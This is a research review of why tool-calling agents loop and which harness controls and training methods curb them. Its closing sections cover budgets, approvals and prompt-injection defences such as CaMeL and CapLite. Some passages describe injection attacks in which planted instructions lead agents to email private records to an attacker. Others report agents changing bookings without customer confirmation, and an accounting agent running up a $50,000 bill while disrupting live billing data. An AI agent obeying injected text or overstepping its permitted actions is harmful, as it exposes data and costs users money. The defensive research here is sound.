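Without a limit, an agent can run indefinitely, but only while the model keeps requesting tool calls. The tools built in early 2026 to make models do this succeeded, but models also do it with no attacker involved, as AgentBench found in 2023. In experiments that ended in May 2025, Ding and colleagues recorded models getting stuck on complex tasks and running up large bills. Studies from the autumn of 2026 examine the causes more directly by changing what the agent remembers or what its tools return and counting how often it repeats itself.

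### The same call with the same result

In DeLoop, Chen and colleagues count a loop when an agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. A single repeat marks the whole run as looping, so a high loop rate doesn't mean that most runs got badly stuck. The looping runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, contained 6.5 repeats on average.

Most of the tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls, with a budget of 30 rounds. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It called a tool that finds the next unvisited server and got the position 3,0. It should then have marked that server as visited, but it repeated the search twice and got 3,0 both times because nothing on the grid had changed. It did mark the server later in the run.

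Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history in context, and in 57.3 percent when the harness compressed the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. The harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and had the same model summarise everything in between. Lowering the threshold to 2,048 tokens raised the loop rate to 64.7 percent.

These thresholds are far below those of working agents. In one of the collections of coding sessions described earlier, the median step had about 30 times as much history as DeLoop's harness allowed. An agent with a larger context would compress its history less often, so the size of the effect would probably be different in working agents.

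The effect also varies between models. The table gives loop rates over the same 300 tasks.

| Model | Compression threshold | Full history | With compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 tokens | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 tokens | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 tokens | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1,400 tokens | 34.0% | 36.0% |
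| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1,400 tokens | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,400 tokens | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Llama looped just as often without compression. The Gemini figures with compression include short runs that never reached the threshold, which dilutes the effect. On the 139 tasks where compression occurred for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its loop rate was 61.9 percent, compared with 33.1 percent on the same tasks with the full history. That comparison may overstate the effect, because a run that repeats itself grows longer and is more likely to reach the threshold, so this selection favours tasks where the compressed agent looped. Compression probably multiplied this model's loop rate by between 1.6, the figure with short runs included, and 1.9, the figure for these 139 tasks.

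### Lost records and ignored ones

Compression could cause loops by removing the record of a call, or merely by making the context harder to use. To distinguish these explanations, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories from 253 tasks. Each history ended just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, identical except that one lacked the most recent completed call and its result, and sampled the model's next action eight times from each version.

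The model repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples when the record was present and in 48.8 percent when it was missing. Since the two versions differed in nothing else, this is good evidence that losing the record causes repeats. It also makes the behaviour look less foolish, because an agent that sees no sign of having run a search has good reason to run it.

Some agents repeat calls that are still in their context. In 25.2 percent of the compressed runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that was still in its context verbatim. In another 32.1 percent, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. The 25.2 percent figure is close to the 29.0 percent loop rate with the full history, so compression seems to add a second group of loops to the one that occurs without it.

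Distance from the call may explain part of the first group. At 150 points where the agent had looped, Chen and colleagues also tested the model with the history cut off immediately after the original call. It repeated the call 4.9 percent of the time. With the full history, which still included the record of the call, it did so 16.5 percent of the time.

Recording past calls in summaries had mixed results. In one test, a single line stating the call and its result prevented repeats almost as well as the full record. But over whole runs, Qwen3-8B looped 62.7 percent of the time when summaries included a ledger of past actions, slightly more than with ordinary summaries. A long list of calls may be harder for a small model to use than one clear note, but the experiments don't test that. Retrieving old messages when they seemed relevant lowered the rate to 42.7 percent, still well above the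 rate with the full history.

### Blocking the repeat

A harness can refuse to run a call that the agent has already made. The blocker in DeLoop returned the earlier result with a warning, and the share of tasks with loops among the calls that ran fell to 5.7 percent.

The blocker hardly changed the model's behaviour. In 71.3 percent of tasks with the blocker and 69.8 percent without it, the model proposed a call it had already run. Average use rose from 23,900 to 24,900 tokens per task because the model still generated every refused call in full and then read the warning. Task success was 25.3 percent with the blocker and 25.1 percent without it.

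A blocker of this kind is still useful when the repeated call has a side effect, such as making a second payment. It can do harm when the call reads information, because it compares calls before they run and can't detect whether the result would be different. In the ordinary compressed runs, 29.9 percent of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new. Returning the old result in those cases gives the agent outdated information.

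### Training against the model's own loops

DeLoop's main proposal is to change the model. Chen and colleagues collected runs on training tasks and looked for places where the agent looped and later did something else. From each place, they took a pair of actions. The bad example is the repeated call, and the good example is the first later action that differs from it and isn't itself a loop. In the server task, the bad example is the repeated search and the good example is marking the server as visited.

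They trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimization, which minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the history before the repeat, y⁺ is the good action and y⁻ is the repeat. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an action, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. β, set to 0.05, scales the bracketed difference, and the function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good action gains probability relative to the repeat. The formula does not depend on whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6 percent of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

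Training cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3 to 6.1 percent and its average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7. Its success rate stayed about the same, at 25.9 percent. In a smaller test, training on random pairs of actions from the same run did not bring a similar improvement, so the gain depends on labelling the loops.

The shorter runs need explaining, because an agent can avoid loops by giving up. Suppose each call an agent makes after compression has at least a δ chance of being a repeat, given what the agent can see. Chen and colleagues prove that if the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, it can average at most ε/δ calls per task after compression. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is half a call per task, so an agent that can't tell old calls from new ones has to stop acting almost entirely to avoid repeating itself.

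DeLoop made the model quicker to stop. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the trained model gave its final answer 24.0 percent of the time, up from 3.6 percent, and chose the recorded good action slightly less often than before. It mainly learned to avoid repeating the call, and often finished instead.

This is only part of the explanation, because the trained model also looped less at the same stage of a run. Among steps 5 to 9, counting from zero, repeats fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent. Stopping early also did little harm to its success rate. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, both models solved 30.1 percent of runs. The original took 13 steps to the trained model's 2.7, and much of that extra work evidently achieved nothing.

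The results were weaker on other tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on a wider mix of pairs still looped in 83.5 percent of runs, down from 96.5 percent, and solved 1.5 percent of tasks, down from 3.5 percent.

### Do loops make agents fail?

Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them. With compression, Qwen3-8B failed 84.9 percent of runs with loops and 67.7 percent of runs without, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 47.6 percent and 11.7 percent. Differences in task difficulty could produce this pattern even if loops were harmless, because harder tasks take more steps, giving the agent more chances both to repeat a call and to make a mistake.

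If loops were the main reason for failure, removing them should raise success. For Qwen3-8B, the two moved almost independently:

| Change to the compressed agent | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Duplicate blocker | 5.7% | 25.3% |
| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| More random choice of words (temperature 0.7) | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Training only on pairs from other environments | 55.3% | 31.3% |

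Differences of four to six points over 300 tasks could be partly due to chance. But removing nearly all the loops barely changed the success rate, and the two changes that came with higher success either raised the loop rate or left it about the same. For this model, loops seem to be more a symptom of problems than their cause.

Larger models gained more from the training. Qwen3-14B went from solving 45.1 percent of tasks to 52.3 percent, and Qwen3-32B from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Something in a model's own pairs besides the reduction in loops must account for the gain, because when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on pairs from the 8-billion-parameter model instead, its loop rate fell even further, to 9.3 percent, but it solved only 44.3 percent of tasks.

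### Two hundred correct choices

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that repetition can itself stop an agent from finishing. The study tested Jev, a decision model that scores a list of options and returns the best one. Unlike the models in most agents, Jev writes no text and doesn't reason step by step, so those models may behave differently.

They first gave Jev 200 single choices from a standard test of function calling. Each offered two to four documented tools and the option of calling none. Jev picked the right tool every time. They then had it carry out whole tasks in three text games, with up to 100 actions each. It solved 77.6 percent of the household tasks in ALFWorld, 54 percent of the tasks in a cooking game and 39 percent in MapReader, a game about finding the way to an object and bringing it back.

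Yu and colleagues counted an action as a repeat from the third time Jev took it in the same observed state. In MapReader, Jev repeated actions in 64 of 100 tasks and solved three of those, while it solved all 36 tasks without repeats. A test with one choice per case can't detect this weakness because there is no earlier action to repeat.

In one ALFWorld task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave until it ran out of actions. These actions suit a task about a microwave, but none of them cools a tomato.

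To deal with this, Yu and colleagues built LoopRoute. When Jev proposes an action that it has taken twice in the same state, the harness discards the proposal and has a language model choose up to two actions before Jev resumes. In the tomato task, the language model opened the microwave and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the job a few steps later. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the helper, the success rate rose to 94.8 percent in ALFWorld, 83 percent in cooking and 97 percent in MapReader.

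In one comparison, the harness replaced each blocked action with Jev's next-best choice without calling a language model. In MapReader, this cut the number of repeats from 5,462 to 42 and raised success from 39 to 62 percent, so repetition had been causing some of the failures. LoopRoute allowed more repeats, 282, but solved far more tasks, because escaping a loop helps only if the next action is useful. DeLoop's blocker may have failed to raise success because it returned the earlier result and let the model repeat the call, though the models and tasks also differ.

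In the second comparison, a language model took over at random moments about as often as it did under LoopRoute. With GLM-5.3 as the helper, random takeovers solved 74 percent of the MapReader tasks and LoopRoute solved 99 percent. In the random version, the helper handed back control after one action, so the gap reflects both the timing and length of the takeovers.

LoopRoute can respond only after a loop has begun, which is too late for some mistakes. In the cooking game, with GPT-6-Astra as the helper, 17 of 100 games still failed, all because Jev had taken an irreversible action.

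### Whether newer models still loop

In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues also let each helper play the games alone, which gives some indication of how recent language models behave. GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved every task in ALFWorld and MapReader, and between 91 and 100 percent of the cooking games. They averaged 8 to 17 actions per task, of the 100 allowed, so long loops can't have been common.

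The study gives no loop rates for these models, so they may still have looped briefly. The tasks were also short, and the models could see the full history. In MapReader and the cooking game, the prompt included instructions to keep track of where they had been and what remained to do. These conditions are close to the best case for avoiding repeats, and the DeLoop results suggest that repetition gets worse when part of the history is missing.

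In DeLoop, more capable models did not consistently loop less. With the full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less than the two lighter Gemini models, but compressing the history raised its rate by more than half. Among the Qwen models, the middle size looped most with the full history, and the smallest looped most with compression. So a better model will probably finish a short task without getting stuck, but these studies did not measure how often the strongest current models repeat calls over a long run with compression.

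### When the tool is at fault

All these agents had working tools. In October 2026, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues tested what happens when the tools break (*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*). They put a program between the agent and its MCP server that could alter, delay or replace results. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 MCP projects.

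| Fault | What the agent gets | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message in place of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | A result with many wrong words or values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | No reply at all | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | A result of the wrong data type | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The right result, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A result with a few small changes | 1.4% |

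The experiment ran 25 tasks with two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses: one from the MCP-Bench benchmark, one built on the OpenAI Agents SDK and one built on LangChain. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most agents still produced an answer, but a much worse one.

After a fault, the agents retried the same tool 21 percent of the time, called a different tool 57 percent of the time, and otherwise stopped calling tools. The total number of calls didn't change detectably in any of the harnesses. Of the 450 runs with faults, 38 contained at least three calls in a row to the same failing tool, and the longest streak was 12 retries.

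The harness affected this behaviour. Of the 38 runs, 25 used the MCP-Bench harness, in which the model draws up a new list of calls every round and has to state whether to continue. In the other two harnesses, the model only has to answer without a tool call to stop. It stopped after 44 to 49 percent of faults in those two, compared with 11 percent in MCP-Bench. MCP-Bench runs also had several times as many calls, and so more opportunities for a streak.

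The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually guessed they had got the arguments or the format wrong, so they tried again with a small change. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, no model worked out whether a fault was permanent. One model, refused access by all three of its tools, wrote "maybe still can try?" and then "Could stop". It continued, and the run ended without an answer.

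More than 99 percent of the faults that occurred were permanent, so almost every retry was bound to fail. The mix of faults came from bug reports, which favour faults that people can reproduce. Outside the experiment, many errors are temporary and worth retrying. The experiment therefore shows that these models handle permanent faults poorly, but not how often retries succeed in general.

An agent can keep going for longer when a fault produces no error message, whereas an error gives the model a reason to try something else. Runs in which every result was wrong but looked successful averaged 7.5 altered results, while runs in which every call returned an error averaged 4.2 error messages. Because the faults affected every call, these figures are roughly the number of calls per run.

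The larger model did not cope measurably better when tools failed. Iannillo and colleagues compared the share of its normal score that each model kept, and the estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. That interval is wide enough that either model could have a useful advantage. The larger model finished 91.1 percent of the runs with faults and the smaller one 95.6 percent, but about half of that gap also appeared in runs without faults. Both models belong to one family, so the result is little help in predicting whether a newer and much stronger model would cope better.

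### The accounting agent

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a far more expensive case from Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An unnamed financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a field that should have been empty, and called a formatting tool to handle the record. When the tool failed, the agent kept trying to correct the problem. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000.

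The agent's behaviour resembles that of the models in the fault experiment, which retried after a permanent fault as if the next attempt might fix it. The agent may not have looped in DeLoop's sense. If it tried a slightly different correction each time, it never made exactly the same call, and a duplicate blocker would have allowed every attempt.

The numbers work out to more than four calls a second, which is strange for a single model calling one tool at a time, since a model typically took between 2 and 15 seconds per turn in the fault experiment. The agent probably made many calls in parallel, started further runs of itself, or ran code that made the calls. Churchill describes the loop as recursive, which would fit the second possibility.

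The calls cost about $3.30 each on average. At Claude Opus 5.5's uncached price, that would buy more than 800,000 input tokens, so either the calls had very large contexts or they went to some other expensive service. Churchill identifies neither the model nor the service, and the story has been retold twice, so it is not enough to establish why the agent kept making calls.

Besides the financial loss, the agent's attempts at a correction disrupted live transactions, since it could both read and write to the company's billing databases.

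## Controls applied before a tool runs

The dispatcher is the last code to handle a tool call before it takes effect, so a check there can prevent a payment or deletion. A step limit only stops the run after a set number of steps, which may already have included payments or deletions. Harnesses from 2022 to 2024 mostly counted steps. Newer ones also check what losses a call could cause, which other call led to it, whether the agent has made it before, and where its arguments came from.

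One reason to apply controls before a call is to limit spending. Foojay's *Building Token Budgets for Spring AI* (2026) describes a web service whose rate limiter counts one request while the agent behind it makes forty paid model calls. A step limit would count those calls but not their cost. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) gave a retrying agent a budget of two cents and ran it under the step limits of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. It overspent in all 30 runs with each framework. It also overspent every time with two products that track money, because they add up the cost only after a call returns. Reserving the money before each call kept all 30 runs within budget. The settings made the runs nearly identical, so the repeats add little evidence beyond the first run.

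### A budget shared by all nested agents

To reserve money, the harness estimates the most a call could cost and subtracts that amount from the balance before the call runs. If the balance is too low, it refuses the call. Suppose that a run and every agent it starts share $5, and that each call to a model or a tool reserves at least two cents:

```python
def reserve(budget, cents):        # budget.left starts at 500
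    cents = max(cents, 2)
    with budget.lock:
        if cents > budget.left:
            return False
        budget.left -= cents
        return True
```

After n calls have passed this check, the harness has subtracted at least 0.02n dollars, so the balance is at most 5 − 0.02n. The check never lets the balance fall below zero. Therefore

0 ≤ 5 − 0.02n, and so n ≤ 250

This proof does not depend on what the model writes, what a tool returns or how deeply the agents nest. The earlier `research` tool could make 8,420 model calls with three levels of 20 turns, but under this budget it can make at most 250. If every call also has a time limit, any cycle that passes through the check must end, because each pass uses at least one of the 250 calls.

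The proof fails if some calls avoid the check. A server that pays for its own model calls doesn't draw on the balance, and neither did the background scripts that Ash left running. Refunds can also invalidate the proof. Khan's software returns the unused part of each reservation, which is sensible for controlling cost, but if calls cost a tenth of a cent each, $5 pays for almost 5,000 of them. To keep the limit of 250 calls, the harness has to retain two cents per call.

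Limiting the total bill also requires that no call cost more than the amount reserved for it. Khan notes that calls to reasoning models can exceed their reservations, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit may not cover. The software's default estimates were cautious, typically four to six times the actual cost. In one trial with a five-cent budget, this led it to refuse 18 of 40 tasks with about a fifth of the money unspent.

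If ten agents run in parallel and each keeps its own $5 count, the combined limit becomes 2,500 calls and $50. A shared count can also fail if checking the balance and subtracting from it are separate steps. With two cents left, enough for one call, three agents could all check the balance before any of them subtracts. All three would then make a call, bringing the total to 252 instead of 250. The lock in the code prevents this by letting only one agent check and subtract at a time.

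Khan reproduced the fault with three parallel agents and a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three agents checked the balance before any of them recorded its spending, and they spent 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units, one agent ran and the other two stopped. Splitting the budget equally among the agents also prevented overspending, but no agent could run because each had only 20 units. A shared balance therefore makes better use of a small budget, while a split prevents one agent from spending all of it.

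*Agent libOS* (2026) takes a middle course, charging each call to the agent that made it and to every agent above it. A child agent can then have its own limit and still be bound by its parent's. Microsoft's cloud service lets an administrator choose between one shared budget and the full amount for each agent, according to its *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026). The request that crosses the limit can still finish, so this control is better suited to managing a monthly bill than to providing the strict guarantee described above.

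Even a perfect budget limits only spending. A single call that deletes a customer database might cost two cents, and sending fifty unwanted emails would cost a dollar. Both would fall within the $5 budget.

### A check on the calls already open

An engineering article on tianpan.co proposes catching re-entry by having the harness record which call started each new call. Before running a call, the harness checks the chain of calls that led to it for the same tool with the same arguments, ignoring trivial formatting differences. If it finds a match, it returns an error explaining that the call would create a cycle. The model can then try something else, which it couldn't do if the run had ended at a step limit.

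This check allows ordinary repetition. A coding agent can still rerun a test after an edit, because the first run has finished and is no longer above the second in the call chain.

The check would miss the earlier `research` example because the inner agent rewords the question, which changes the arguments. The article therefore recommends a separate limit on depth. With a limit of three, an agent could still take thirty turns but could not start a fourth agent inside the third. The check also misses the support agent that reacts to its own ticket comments, because each run ends before the next begins.

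tianpan.co states that exact matching catches most cases in production but gives no measurements. The evidence for ancestor checks is engineering advice.

### Repeated calls and legitimate polling

A harness can also look for repetition among finished calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that converts each tool name and its arguments into a short fingerprint and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. Its developers added this check after the agent kept repeating actions such as reading a file that did not exist, which their step counts were too coarse to catch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also checking whether the agent's state has changed over the last few steps. This could catch a loop in which every call is different, but it needs a usable record of the state. The files in a code repository provide one,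 but progress on a research question is much harder to record.

These detectors treat repeated status checks on a slow job as a loop. Suppose an agent starts a 30-minute video export and calls `get_export_status` once a minute. The name and arguments never change, so a detector that allows three identical calls stops the agent after three minutes. Comparing the results of the calls helps only if the results differ. Under Chen and colleagues' definition of a loop, a changing status such as "41 percent done" would pass, but thirty results of "running" would count as 29 repeats.

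A false alarm here stops the user from getting the export, and the agent may start a second one. Letting the agent continue uses 30 calls, or 60 cents if each costs two cents. The detector can therefore be lenient when a budget also limits the agent. Accepting any new result as progress would be too lenient, however, because the malicious tools that withheld their results also reported a new stage each time. A better design has the handler wait for the export, up to a time limit, and return once. The harness then makes one tool call, and the model doesn't have to process its history again every minute.

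The harness's response to a detected loop also matters. *AgentLoop* (2026) scores the similarity of successive calls and results, then lets the agent continue, has it answer from the evidence so far, or stops it. *RADAgent* (2026), which uses open models to run genetic-sequencing software, responds to repeated calls by making the model write a summary. This stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two reached the call cap.

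That result is encouraging, but the 14 cases came from six sessions, and the controlled test used simulated models the researchers had programmed to either obey or ignore the instruction. DeLoop's duplicate blocker did worse because the model kept proposing repeats. Ending the search and requesting an answer may work better than refusing one call at a time, though nobody has compared the two on the same agent.

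### Tools that fail and actions that happen twice

A **circuit breaker** counts a tool's failures and disables the tool for a while once they reach a threshold. After the pause it lets one call through, and if that call succeeds, it restores the tool. This would suit a case like that of the accounting agent, whose attempts all failed but may each have differed slightly. The count has to cover every run, or an agent that starts copies of itself would start a new count with each copy.

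A breaker does not detect a tool that returns wrong results without an error. It can also block good work. If one corrupted record makes a formatting tool fail, disabling the tool also stops the agent from processing the sound records. In the fault experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, agents seldom called the same failing tool three times in a row, so a breaker set to open after three consecutive failures would rarely have opened. The case for breakers in agents rests on engineering advice, such as Bertram's *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (2026).

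**Idempotency keys.** A payment can succeed while the reply gets lost. The harness records a timeout and tries again, and the customer pays twice. Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026) recommends an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same through every retry of one intended action:

1. The harness builds the key from the step in the task, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and an identifier for this run of the step.
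2. The service looks up the key. If it has stored a result, it returns that result without acting.
3. If not, the service claims the key in a single database operation that only one caller can win.
4. The winner performs the action and stores the result. Any other caller waits for it.

An idempotency key must stay the same when an action is retried and change when the action is new. If the key contained only the tool and its arguments, February's rent payment would have the same key as January's, and the service would return January's receipt without paying. Adding a new random number on every attempt would make the service treat each retry as a new payment.

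Even a well-built idempotency key may not prevent a duplicate when the model repeats an action. After context compression, an agent may have no record that it paid an invoice, so it may plan the payment as a new step and get a new key. Using the invoice number in the key instead of the run identifier would prevent this, but only if each invoice needs exactly one payment. Keys also don't stop the loop, because the agent can keep repeating the request and reading the same stored receipt. Idempotency keys are standard in payment systems, but the evidence for their use in agents is again engineering advice.

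### Tools for each stage, and human approval

Some actions are acceptable only after something else has happened. For example, an airline's agent should cancel a booking only after the customer has agreed. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a library in which developers state when each tool is available. On every turn, the harness sends the model only the tools for the current stage and rejects calls to any other tool before the handler runs.

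Sikaroudi tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The agent had two stages and could look things up in both, but it could change bookings only if the customer's latest message contained a word such as "yes". Sikaroudi had the customers answer the first request for confirmation by telling the agent to just do it and stop asking.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
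|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Staged tools | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Staged tools | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The control was certain to produce zero violations, because it uses the same definition of a yes as the test for violations. The informative results are how often the standard agent broke a rule stated plainly in its prompt, and that blocking the violations made no statistically significant difference to success. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as expected.

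The rule is still crude, since "Yes, but not that one" would open the booking tools. Once they are open, the agent can also make a change other than the one it described. Stages also don't guarantee that the agent will finish. Sikaroudi's library checks that every stage can lead to a final one, but an agent can move back and forth between looking up and changing bookings until its budget runs out.

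The library can also reserve a step for a person. In its refund example, the agent can verify the customer and propose an amount, but only the application's approver can release the money. The question shown to the approver uses the handler's actual value, not the model's description of it. Approval should apply to that exact call, including its arguments and destination, so that the model can't change the amount afterwards.

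Of these controls, only human approval can stop an individual deletion that is permitted but would be a mistake. It needs an attentive person, so developers have to save it for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

None of these automatic checks stops a model from reading an attacker's text and then choosing the next tool. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which separates the two. Suppose that a manager asks the earlier support agent for a summary of this week's complaints on the forum:

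1. A planning model receives the request and the tool definitions, but no tool results. It writes a program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool result in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. When the program has to process untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value came from. Before every tool call, it can check those sources against a security policy.

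The program might look like this:

```python
posts = read_forum("complaints this week")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these posts", posts)
send_message("manager@shop.example", summary)
```

If a post contains an instruction to look up a customer and email the record elsewhere, no record is read or sent, because the program contains no call to `read_records`. The attacker can still corrupt the summary. A request that needs customer records is riskier, because the program will then call all three tools and untrusted text may affect their arguments. CaMeL therefore also needs the policies in step 4, such as one that forbids sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

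In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, it reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, even without any security policies. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (from 36.1 to 0.5 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 24.6 to 0.4 percent). Without CaMeL, the share was already 1.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

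On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent could not tell which action it needed until it had read a result. For the strongest models, the measured loss was much larger than the measured gain. However, the gain was measured against a fixed set of attacks. CaMeL's restriction on the sequence of calls would also hold against new attacks, which a model that resisted the tested ones might not resist.

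The restriction does not carry over from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues had an orchestrating agent collect job applicants' details from a database and pass a summary to a notification agent. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary. The orchestrator's planning model never received it, but the notification agent received the summary as part of its own instructions, and its planning model added an email to the attacker. Sending instructions and data separately between agents reduced successful attacks to zero and lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

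### How much usefulness a fixed plan gives up

CaMeL hurts small models' performance more because they often can't write the program it requires. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five defences on 15 open models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. In three of the other defences, the agent's model writes its own restrictions: a list of privileges in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, and a planned sequence with conditions on the arguments in DRIFT.

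| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.00% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

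Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but with one model 68 percent of its runs never produced a working program. This control against unwanted paths also created a retry loop, because the harness sent faulty programs back for up to ten rounds of repair. That loop is part of why CaMeL used the most tokens. Xu and colleagues ran every system themselves with reasoning switched off, which may have disadvantaged the defences that require a program or a policy.

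Their own system, CapLite, requires less of the model. Before the agent reads any results, the planning model lists the calls that will change something, and nothing can add to that list later. Ordinary code then runs a listed call only if its recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request. An attacker therefore can't redirect a payment to an account the user never mentioned, but the agent also needs the user's confirmation to email an address it has to look up. CapLite doesn't protect the body of a message or the final answer, and its task completion rate under attack was 21 percentage points lower than that of the undefended agents.

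Plans become harder to write when the agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks with ordinary tools. The agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could also choose which of the planned branches the agent followed. For instance, if a plan includes a click to close a cookie notice, an advertisement that imitates the notice can get the agent to make that planned click and open a malicious site.

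Allowing the agent to revise its plan recovers some flexibility. In *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), when a step fails, the planner receives a reason from a fixed list, never an explanation in the failing agent's own words. It can then change the unfinished steps with a small set of permitted operations, and the new plan must satisfy the original policies.

Kaer blocked 92.3 and 88.0 percent of attacks when run with two recent OpenAI models. ControlValve, an earlier defence, blocked 69.8 and 80.4 percent, and an undefended system blocked 35.0 and 47.8 percent. Kaer also completed more ordinary tasks than ControlValve (64.3 and 65.7 percent, against 54.3 and 34.3 percent). The researchers wrote the benchmark themselves and designed its tasks to require replanning, which favours a system that can replan. Mallick and colleagues also note that a malicious agent may try to cause endless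 replanning, which is another reason to count every revision against the shared budget.

### Where the approaches conflict and combine

The argument for limits in the harness is that they work without the model's cooperation. The loops Hou and colleagues found lacked a bound, and adding one is usually a small change. But a limit can't make the agent's work useful, and by the time the harness refuses a call, the model has already written it and the user has paid for it.

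Training can reduce that waste directly, as the shorter runs after DeLoop's training showed. Improving an agent's general performance may not be enough, because *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how well five frontier agents performed and how well they judged their remaining budget. It also found that training could improve this judgement. Training only changes how likely an agent is to take an action, so a payment system can't rely on it alone. A model that has learned to avoid identical calls with identical results may also abandon a slow export when it should keep waiting.

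Fixed plans offer the strongest protection against instructions in data, and they suit tasks whose steps are known beforehand, such as sending a weekly summary. They work poorly for debugging, where each test result determines what to try next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), quoted by Willison, accepts this limitation and recommends agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends mostly on what the tools can do. Letting an agent choose its steps as it goes is reasonable when it edits code in an isolated copy, but too risky when it can send customer records to any address.

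A stricter registry removes paths before any model chooses a tool. Taking `send_message` away from the support agent reduces its nine ordered pairs of calls to four and makes that leak impossible, but the agent can then no longer write to customers. Fixed plans also depend on the registry. Xu and colleagues assume that tools and their documentation are trustworthy, and CapLite uses verbs such as "get" and "send" in a tool's name and description to decide whether the tool only reads data. It could therefore mistake a deletion tool called `get_cleanup`, whose description begins "Get rid of old records", for a read-only one. Identifying tools by their origin helps keep out an unknown server's version, but someone still has to check what the trusted version does.

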